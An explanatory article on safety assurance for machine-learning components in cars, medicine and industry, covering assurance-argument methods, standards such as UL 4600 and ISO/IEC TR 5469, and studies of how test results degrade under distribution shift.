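AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method that the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the argument. The SMIRK safety case uses adapted versions of these templates. Hawkins was a lead author of AMLAS, and his stop sign example follows much the same steps.

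The method addresses the machine learning component, although its authors insist that safety claims are meaningful only within the wider system. ISO/PAS 8800 is limited to road vehicles but covers more of the surrounding work, such as hardware faults and data collection in the field. Templates make it harder to forget a step, but people still have to complete and check them by hand. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that this manual work may not scale to large systems with several machine learning components.

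#### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, puts more emphasis on what happens after release. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that an argument is valid under this standard only if every claim is supported by evidence based on objective data. Developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the measurements violate it, the claim is false. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. Others give early warning, for example by tracking a rise in low-confidence classifications.

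Herd, Heinemann and colleagues try this in a simulator with a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In the tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. They convert r successes and s failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2) = 0.956
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2) = 0.043
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2) = 0.0008

The uncertainty is tiny because it depends only on the number of cones. It would be just as small if all 2,440 stood beside one road on one sunny afternoon. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add extra uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the dataset, though how much to add is a matter of judgement. The argument depends at least as much on what the evidence covers as on how much evidence there is.

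During operation, the indicator is the share of nearby cones that the detector misses. Confidence in the claim grows slowly while this share stays below the threshold and drops at once when it reaches the threshold. The simulator has the position of every cone, but a real car would need to get the positions from another source, such as a second sensor or people who label recordings.

#### Unknown unsafe scenarios

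ISO 21448 directly addresses conditions missing from the list. A triggering condition is something in the surroundings that exposes a weakness in the system, such as a large umbrella that hides a pedestrian. Once developers know about a triggering condition, they can add training images or restrict the system. Under ISO 21448, developers aim to identify as many unknown triggering conditions as possible and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

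The second part is difficult because it concerns conditions that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing method, which biologists use for undiscovered species, gives a rough estimate. Suppose 10,000 hours of test driving reveal 40 triggering conditions, 12 of which occur only once. Further driving will then reveal new ones at about 12 per 10,000 hours, or one every 830 hours. If the developers judge this rate too high, they have to keep driving. The estimate assumes that later driving resembles the test driving, and it does not show how dangerous the undiscovered conditions are.

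### Conditions that matter to the model

Critics can object that the model may respond to something other than the conditions people chose. Equivalence classes in conventional software depend on the code treating all inputs in a class alike, so that one test above 2.6 bar can stand for all higher pressures. A network is not guaranteed to treat all rainy images alike. For example, a pedestrian detector might rely on the stripes of a zebra crossing if most pedestrians in the training images were on one. The company could then test the detector in every kind of weather and light without noticing that it misses people who cross elsewhere.

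Random sampling within each condition is a partial answer. If a fifth of pedestrians cross away from the stripes, the chance that 30 randomly chosen encounters include none of them is about 0.1%. The 0.6% limit for clear days therefore holds whatever the network relies on, as long as the test encounters fairly sample those on clear days. To this extent, the argument from coverage needs the same statistics as the argument from bounds. But 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing a situation that arises in 1 of 10,000 encounters.

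Developers can also use the model's failures to improve the list. They look for what the missed pedestrians have in common, add it as a new condition, and collect data for it. Burton recommends analysing failures in this way as well as looking for possible causes in advance. Failure analysis works well for weaknesses that cause many failures but badly for those that cause few.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping the conditions separate after release as well. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as a windy night without rain, and estimates the failure rate in each one. Much of the evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs in the car without controlling it. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if the estimated probability of rain is 70%, a correct detection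 counts as 0.7 of a success for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

The formula used for the traffic cones gives an uncertainty of 0.2 for a situation with 8 observations and 0.002 for one with 998. Engineers can therefore see which situations lack evidence, whereas a single pooled failure rate would hide this. However, Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If the detector depends on zebra crossings and "crossing" is not one of the features, the assumption is false and the method will not reveal this.

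The objection is weaker when a model has only a few well-understood inputs. The battery charge estimator that Skoglund and colleagues studied has no complex sensors, so its developers can cover combinations of current, voltage and temperature far more thoroughly than anyone can cover street scenes. They also assess conventional preprocessing code under ISO 26262, even when it belongs to the AI system, so the argument about the model has less to cover.

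### Arguments that are persuasive and wrong

The company seeking approval usually writes the argument, and readers may accept a well-written one without noticing that a step is missing. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show how easily this happens. They added a conservative correction for detectors that draw imprecise boxes around pedestrians, and wrote an assurance case for its effectiveness. When they translated the case into formal logic and tried to prove it, they found that it was missing necessary claims and mathematical concepts. They were specialists arguing about one narrow measure, so an argument about a whole vehicle probably has more gaps.

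Formal proof is a good remedy where it is possible, but it cannot establish that a list of weather conditions is complete. For such steps, assessors can look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or piece of evidence might be invalid. Giving each claim a numerical confidence score is a less convincing safeguard. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges that these scores depend on subjective judgements about the individual claims, so the writer's bias can affect them.

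Supporters can fairly reply that a bound can also mislead. The Airbus speech model passed its check against a bound even though it got 91% of words wrong on unfamiliar recordings. A reviewer who asked which accents and airports the data covered would have found the problem quickly. But a bound has a stated size, which a reviewer can reject as too large. ISO/PAS 8800 requires "sufficient measures" and test cases that "adequately verify" the requirements, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a product meets those conditions.

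More specific requirements have been slow to arrive. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* was to contain general requirements, but ISO abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026 without giving a reason. The new series it began later that year may provide the missing requirements.

Large language models make coverage even harder, because a passenger can say almost anything to a car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds an assurance argument about one hazard, delayed steering, and finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models. One problem is latency, since a correct answer may come too late. Another is value alignment, which concerns whether the model pursues the aims people intended. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this in only a few short sections. The carmaker also depends on the model's provider for part of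 the evidence, because many important decisions were made before the model reached the car.

Supporters of assurance arguments are cautious about the approach's progress. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, write that gaps remain before autonomous AI systems can reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional ones, and that combined extensions to current practice "may go some way" towards reducing them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends limiting the complexity of the conditions in which a system operates. For example, people could plausibly list all the conditions for a pedestrian detector on a shuttle that runs on one fenced site, at walking pace and in daylight.

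## Whether test results hold when operating inputs differ

A bound from test data holds only if operating inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and a coverage argument holds only if the listed conditions capture the differences that affect the model. Researchers have checked both assumptions on image classifiers, driving systems and medical models, and neither reliably holds.

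### The same detector with more night driving

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and 10% of the test images were taken at night. Its miss rate in the test is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. If half of operation is at night, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5%, or 2.75%, even though the model is the same and the test set covered both conditions.

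A larger test set doesn't help. With 10,000 independent test images, the Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence gives an upper bound of about 2.6% on the true miss rate, which is already too low. With a million images, the margin shrinks to 0.16 percentage points, which makes the company more confident in the wrong figure.

A coverage argument with a limit of 1% for each condition would reveal the problem. A company with a single limit for all conditions could still work out how much night driving there can be before its claim is false. If p is the share of encounters that happen at night, the miss rate in percent is 0.5 + 4.5p, which is below 1% only if p is below about 11%.

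However, the 5% is itself an average. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 20% on unlit roads, and a sixth of the night images came from unlit roads. In a rural area where half of night encounters are on unlit roads, it would miss 11% at night and 5.75% overall. Someone using a list that contains only "day" and "night" could not predict this increase.

The total change in the error rate therefore has two parts:

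E′ − E = Σ (p′ₖ − pₖ)eₖ + Σ p′ₖ(e′ₖ − eₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of condition k in the test, eₖ is the error rate in that condition, and the primed symbols are the same quantities in operation. In the rural example, the first sum is 1.8 percentage points, which the company can calculate in advance from its test results and an estimate of the new mix of conditions. The second sum is 3 points, which the company can measure only with data from the new roads.

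### Early replications

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model classified 82.9% of the old images correctly (95% confidence interval 82.5% to 83.2%), but only 72.2% of the new ones.

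Chance explains only about one point of the drop. The results also count against overfitting to the old test sets, on which developers had been tuning models for almost a decade. Overfitting should have made newer models gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

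Neither collection has an operational design domain. The nearest equivalent is the source of the images and the labelling instructions. The new images matched both, so the shift was within the stated conditions, and it's hard to see what further condition would have captured it. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the old test sets were still a good way to choose between two models, though a poor guide to how often the chosen model would be right.

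A sepsis model is a less clear-cut case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in 2018 the American company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

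These were ordinary hospital patients, so the model was within its intended use. But not all of the drop is due to distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. Epic and the researchers therefore counted different things as errors, so the difference between their results is not a generalisation gap.

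The unit of counting can affect test results as much as the definition does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

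### Driving at night and in bad weather

An object detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, left a detector unchanged and looked for thresholds that would keep the average share of missed objects within 20%. With a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The data used to set that threshold included fog, so the failure occurred within the stated conditions. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% of objects in all four conditions and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

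A detection threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not drive sensibly with that many false alarms, so this detector needs more training or input from another sensor at night.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in conditions absent from training. The table shows how much of their clear-weather average precision the detectors lost.

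| Condition | Loss averaged over cars, buses, trucks and pedestrians | Loss for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

These shifts were all outside the training conditions. The night average is less reliable than it looks, because it weights the four classes equally and the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 829 pedestrians. In fog, the average obscures a drop in the pedestrian score, partly because the best detector's score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, based on just 23 buses.

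The bad-weather images also came from a different dataset, so other differences between the two datasets may have contributed. But *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports a sharp drop for a detector trained on daytime images and tested on night-time images from the same dataset.

A complete list of conditions can still mislead if developers test each condition on its own. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to drive in a simulator, then changed up to three of five factors: the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Moving from day to night cut performance by about 31%, as did moving from countryside to city, while moderate rain cut it by about 7%.

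The effect of combined changes was not the sum of their separate effects. Some pairs partly offset each other, but changing both the season and the time of day was especially harmful. The tests deliberately used conditions outside those in training. If a company wants to include such conditions, separate tests in winter and at night do not establish how well a system drives on a winter night.

### Medical models at new sites

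In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The product gives each mammogram a score of up to 100, where a high score suggests cancer. The researchers first chose the best single threshold for the whole programme, 23, and then the best threshold for each X-ray device.

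| X-ray device | Cancers | Found with a threshold of 23 | Found with the device's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 87.8% (threshold 37) |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 90.5% (threshold 30) |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 77.1% (threshold 16) |

At the common threshold, the product found 83.8% of cancers overall, but its detection rate on each of the three devices was different. The overall rate depends on the programme's mix of devices, just as the 0.95% miss rate depends on the share of night images. The product's licence covered all three devices, so the shift was within the stated conditions, yet the programme and its radiologists had not known that detection differed between devices. According to the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on Philips images.

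With only 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the Philips device runs from 48% to 81%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The results with separate thresholds are probably too good, because the same images were used to choose the thresholds and measure the results.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google model studied in Britain's National Health Service. On the mammograms of 115,973 women, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the model found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the model at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect any decisions.

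With thresholds based on the older data, the model flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The screening services and intended patients were unchanged, so this shift also fell within the stated conditions. Kelly and colleagues attribute it to several changes over eight years, including newer X-ray machines and human readers who recalled fewer healthy women. The thresholds no longer suited the newer data, although the model still ranked the images about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods.

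The second version of the sepsis model had a similar problem. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, again within its intended use. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. But the score threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more false alarms than it expected.

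The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of the total. Narrowing the operating conditions improved the reported result without helping the excluded patients.

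*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found lower performance on external data in all of them, though the size of the drop varied a great deal. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals. Another model kept its sensitivity on older trauma patients, but its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. Whether these older patients were within the model's stated conditions depends on whether the developers had specified an age range.

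Test results do sometimes hold in new settings. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that researchers tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of another health system. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong but says such results are uncommon.

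### What standards ask of test data

Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Under the principles, test data should represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data. Developers should consider whether the two sets share patients, sites or data collection methods. The principles also call for tests in clinically relevant conditions and for monitoring after release. They are guidance and set no numerical limits.

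Testing a model at independent sites is particularly important. If a company randomly splits one hospital's records into training and test sets, the test patients can all be new to the model, but they still went through the same scanners and routines as the training patients. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI, therefore recommends testing at several institutions, reporting results for each site as well as the average, and testing again as clinical practice changes.

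The 22,673 mammograms represented the Swiss programme well, but the average result did not reveal the weakness. Separate results for each device would have revealed it. Representative data also go out of date, as the older British mammograms did.

In aviation, the distributions in the operational design domain are the reference. For the pedestrian detector, they would show the difference between 10% and 50% night driving. Developers also use the domain to define what the machine learning constituent should do with out-of-distribution inputs, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The description of the whole system should include scenarios beyond its design limits and the fallback for each.

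### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles the development data. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built one into a system that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft's electronics from their voltage at different currents. The detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The autoencoder restores the measured curves of known lamps well, so a large error suggests that something else is connected. In that case the system does not classify the device, because treating another device as a lamp could start a fire.

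Street scenes are much harder to check than voltage curves. Taylor and colleagues needed to know the weather to choose the right threshold, but their camera-only estimators could not isolate fog. The detector's own confidence can be just as unhelpful. For the best detector in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the average mismatch between confidence and correctness fell from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, even though its average precision fell by more than half. The mismatch covers only the objects that the detector reports, so it leaves out missed pedestrians, which have no confidence score. Two of the other detectors had a larger mismatch at night.

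Even an accurate out-of-distribution detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Then only about 9% of its flags are correct. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. A car using it could not stop or hand over to the driver each time.

A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Four of the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained without foggy images lost less than 1% of their average precision for cars in fog. A monitor that rejected every foggy image would have discarded correct detections.

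By contrast, each Swiss mammogram could look unremarkable by itself, because a single low score is normal for a healthy woman. But about two thirds of the Philips images scored 4 or less, compared with roughly a quarter of those from the other two devices. Comparing 100 images from each device would have shown this difference.

### Monitoring in operation

Monitoring compares batches of inputs or results over time, so it can detect shifts that can't be seen in single images. The main difficulty is that the true answers arrive late, if at all. Kelly and colleagues could not wait years to learn which cancers the model had missed, so they tracked its recall rate instead. After about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

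The recall rate is only a rough substitute for accuracy. It also rises when more of the women have cancer, as happened in the second part of the trial. Accuracy is hard to monitor because cancers are rare. The trial included 73 cancers in about two months, or roughly nine a week. If the model went from finding 90% of them to finding 80%, it would miss about one more a week, which is easy to mistake for chance variation.

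Checking that a model works equally well for different groups takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison with human readers needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group of women. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the trial's own cancer rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

Inputs are quicker to monitor than errors if the developers know which inputs matter. The company with the pedestrian detector needs only a clock and a record of encounters to notice that the share of encounters at night has risen above 11%. A screening programme can record which device produced each image.

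When an assumption fails, the company has to revisit every claim that depends on it. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for re-evaluation during operation for this purpose. The new mammography thresholds brought recalls closer to the human rate, but a stricter threshold can also miss more cancers. The 54.1% from the first part of the study applied to the old thresholds and images, so it could no longer support a claim about the adjusted system.

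### Which definitions fit these findings

The detectors trained only by day failed to generalise at night in the broader sense used in some work on road vehicles. Under the definitions in EASA's glossary and the space agencies' handbook, this was not a failure to generalise, because their training did not cover night.

For shifts inside the stated conditions, the glossary definition is too narrow, because a model could satisfy it and still do much worse with more night driving, slightly harder photos or a different X-ray device. EASA's gap formula fits these cases better because it uses the error in operation, but only if the developer states the operating distribution. Recht and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean the chance difference between a model's result on the new test set and its true error on images of that kind, which is much smaller. In their terms, most of the 11-point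 drop on ImageNet is a "distribution gap". An engineer who combined their figures with EASA's formula would badly underestimate the danger.

The mammography trial also supports making the error metric explicit in the formula. Judged by its AUC, the Google model generalised almost perfectly over eight years, but its recall rate was more than double that of the human readers. The metric in a safety claim has to include the threshold that the product uses.

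The second sepsis model gives some support to the glossary's view that generalisation is a property of the learning algorithm. Each health system tuned the model on its own patients, so the four results describe four different trained models, produced by one procedure that worked at all four sites. A fifth hospital could reasonably expect the same procedure to produce a useful model, but it would still have to test that model to find a safe threshold.

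## Whether the kind of AI technology should decide which rules apply

A company can test a trained model only after paying for the data and the training, but it has to choose a safety standard long before that. In general functional safety, ISO and IEC propose that the choice depend partly on the kind of AI technology the company plans to use.

### AI in IEC 61508-3

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, lists techniques and, at each safety integrity level (SIL), recommends each one, recommends against it or is neutral. The 2010 edition is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it at every higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

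The entry looks narrower than this summary. It is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a table of architecture techniques next to fault detection and recovery, so it seems to be about programs that use AI to correct faults. It's unclear whether it covers a network that recognises pedestrians. An assessor who reads it broadly would object to a three-rule decision tree at SIL 2 as much as to a deep network. On either reading, the entry recommends against a technique rather than banning it, so ISO/IEC's remark that some standards forbid AI must refer to other documents. The entry is under review for future editions.

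### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 has a finer scheme. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, contains the classes in full:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
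- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

A usage level describes what the AI does. Most of the examples here are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A program that diagnoses worn sensors |
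| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps to write braking software |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that makes overpressure rarer, so that the safety valve has to open less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant on a separate processor |

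ISO/IEC then combine the two scales:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known at publication |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The six usage levels and three technology classes make 18 combinations, but there are only three different answers about which rules apply. According to a footnote, the appropriate requirements for Class II vary with the usage level, and developers have to work them out from existing standards and the rest of the report. The clearest rule is that ISO/IEC allow learning in service only at level D.

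Class III is surprisingly strict at level C, which includes AI that further reduces risk and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A company that adds an opaque network as an extra safeguard still has no recognised way to justify it.

The railway industry also distinguishes between uses of AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue entry for a 2026 draft amendment to the European railway software standard, lists tasks such as prioritising test cases and drafting documentation. These are development tasks, so they belong at level B even if the tool is a large neural network.

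Each element of a system has its own class. For example, ISO/IEC puts the C++ libraries that run a neural network in Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The deep learning model that uses those libraries is more likely to be in Class II or III.

### The three-stage realisation principle

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, ISO and IEC divide an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. The model is trained in the second stage and used in the product in the third.

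At each stage, developers choose desirable properties, break them down into topics, and find methods that address each topic. They derive acceptance criteria, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty, from these methods. An overall argument then has to show that the criteria fit a general standard of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

One example is a car that uses a deep neural network (DNN) to interpret camera images. ISO/IEC rate it A1 and Class II, and choose seven properties, including generalisation, which they express as the question "Can the DNN interpolate across input domain?" Domain shift is a separate property, which concerns whether the network is operating within the domain of its training data. A detector that works only by day would therefore have a domain shift problem at night, much as in EASA's glossary. ISO/IEC assign generalisation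 to the output stage alone, which is odd because developers influence it mainly through the data and the training.

The seven properties produce 12 combinations of property and stage, but the example works through only one, how to specify the dataset during training. It includes a labelling policy under which two people annotate every image and a third checks a random 10%. A second example, a warehouse robot that stops when a network's depth image shows a safety violation, also works through only one of its 12 combinations. ISO/IEC place both networks in Class II because methods are available for the chosen properties, but neither example shows this for its other 11 combinations.

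Another annex comes closer to specifying the Class II requirements. It grades measures by how demanding the safety requirements are. For reliability and robustness, the measures include cross-validation at the low level, adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) at the middle level, and formally checked robust training at the high level.

### Applying IEC 61508-3 to AI elements

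In Annex A, ISO/IEC interpret each technique in IEC 61508-3 for AI and mark many of them simply as applicable. They mainly distinguish elements that are the same in every product, such as software libraries, from elements that depend on the use, such as trained models. Coding standards work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models.

Traceability is difficult when a requirement is hard to specify fully. A requirement to detect all pedestrians, for example, would have to cover every possible appearance, including a person in a wheelchair. ISO/IEC point out that some standards for safety sensors avoid this problem by defining person detection through measurable quantities, such as a certain number of pixels that return a value within a tolerance. Engineers can trace such a requirement whatever technology the sensor uses.

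Some techniques are easy to apply but lose most of their value. For example, structural test coverage measures how much of a program's code, including its branches, the tests have executed. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so one image may execute all the code that describes the network, and a company could report 100% coverage after a single test. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the measure is less expressive for models and that covering the input space can be difficult.

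They also suggest limiting a model's size by its number of parameters, nodes or layers instead of its lines of code, but give no figure. According to a note, the annex is for Class I elements, yet many of its comments concern models that would normally be in Class II. The annex is therefore most useful as a guide to where conventional techniques stop working.

### Classifying three models

Suppose a factory wants to shut down a motor before a bearing fails and injures someone. Sensors measure temperature, vibration and current.

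#### A small decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 90 °C. A tree with three levels has at most seven questions and eight outcomes, so engineers can read all of it. ISO/IEC allow Class I for learned parameters that engineers analyse and verify after training, so this tree can qualify.

Reading the tree shows exactly what it does but not whether 90 °C is the right limit. If the training data came from one motor in a cool building, the limit may be wrong elsewhere. The engineers need an independent reason for it, such as the temperature at which the bearing grease breaks down. Here ISO/IEC refer to "validated engineering knowledge", which existing safety processes can review.

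A decision tree with 20 levels can have more than a million outcomes, and ISO/IEC warn that trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand. A small tree clearly belongs in Class I, but a large one made with the same method may not.

#### A support vector machine on three signals

A linear support vector machine for the same motor has three weights and a constant. If all three weights are positive and a high score triggers the shutdown, a rise in temperature, vibration or current can never cancel the shutdown. Engineers can prove this from the signs of the weights, so Class I is reasonable if they can also justify the values.

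A version that uses a similarity function might keep 400 training examples. Each has three signal values and one weight, so with a constant the model contains 1,601 numbers. Nobody can read these as a rule, but because there are only three inputs, engineers can calculate the output on a fine grid and prove how much it can change between grid points. The model could still be in Class I if they know what the output should be at each point. If the only source of right answers is the training data, Class II is more appropriate.

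#### A deep network on camera images

ISO/IEC's examples put camera networks in Class II. The linear pedestrian detector described earlier would probably be in Class II as well, because nobody can specify which combinations of edges make up a pedestrian. The usual explanation for the networks' classification, that they have too many parameters to understand, would not apply to this detector, which has only 3,781 parameters and a formula that fits on one line.

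In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls a domain precise to the extent that questions in it have determinate answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. Whether a pressure exceeds 2.6 bar is a precise question. It is much vaguer whether a half-hidden shape counts as a pedestrian, and using a simpler model does not make that question any more precise.

### A network that engineers can check completely

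Suppose a neural network controls the pressure vessel's safety valve. It receives readings from two pressure sensors, each with 256 possible values, and must open the valve if either reading is 2.6 bar or more. The network has four hidden units and 17 parameters.

There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them in well under a second and compare each output with the requirement. If every output is right, generalisation is no longer an issue, because no inputs are left unseen. The engineers have to run the check on the valve's own processor, because rounding differences could change an output near the limit. A greyscale window of 64 by 128 pixels has about 10^19,728 possible inputs, which is too many to check this way.

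Few conventional programs get such a thorough test, so a rule that rejected this network because it is a neural network would make no sense. The engineers could replace the network with an 8-kilobyte table of its 65,536 answers. If the table doesn't count as AI, the usage level changes from A1 to B1, although the valve behaves exactly as before.

| Trained model | What engineers can check | Likely class |
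|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 8 outcomes | Every rule, against engineering knowledge | I |
| Decision tree with a million outcomes | Individual rules, but not the whole | II |
| Linear support vector machine, 3 signals | The effect of each signal | I |
| Linear support vector machine, pedestrians | The formula, but not what it should detect | II |
| Network with 17 parameters, two sensors | Every output, against the requirement | I |
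| Deep network on camera images | Samples of outputs | II or III |

Each method appears once in Class I and once outside it, because the class depends on whether engineers can analyse the particular trained model and whether the application provides a specification to check it against. The method still gives a fair first guess at the class, since most neural networks are large and most of them do vaguely defined tasks.

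The class also depends on the required risk reduction, since a technology belongs in Class II only if additional methods achieve the "necessary" amount. Higher integrity levels require far more tests, so the same network could be in Class II at SIL 2 and Class III at SIL 4.

### The case for classes

The classes help most at the start of a project. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot realise before training that its camera network will be in Class II at best. They could use a conventional laser scanner for the protective stop and use the network only to slow the robot down earlier when people are near. The network would move from level A1 to level C, and its failure would no longer be critical. Discovering the network's class only after two years of collecting images would be far more expensive.

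The scheme also keeps a strength of existing standards by letting a supplier have a software library assessed once and sell it for many products. Each developer can then concentrate on the model. ISO/IEC give the example of TensorRT, which they describe as a certified tool for converting trained models for use in a product. Training software is usually a general commercial product with no certificate.

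Ladkin supports the general idea that the kind of technology matters. He writes that standard verification mostly works for symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, but not for machine learning. Even a rough division into classes is an improvement on IEC 61508-3, which has a single entry for all AI.

### The case against classes

The main weakness is that the classification comes too late to guide the choice of standard. Developers can't assign Class II until they have found methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, and by then they have done much of the safety analysis. Before training, they can only predict the class. A team that expects a small, readable decision tree may end up with a large one, and its choice of standard would then be wrong.

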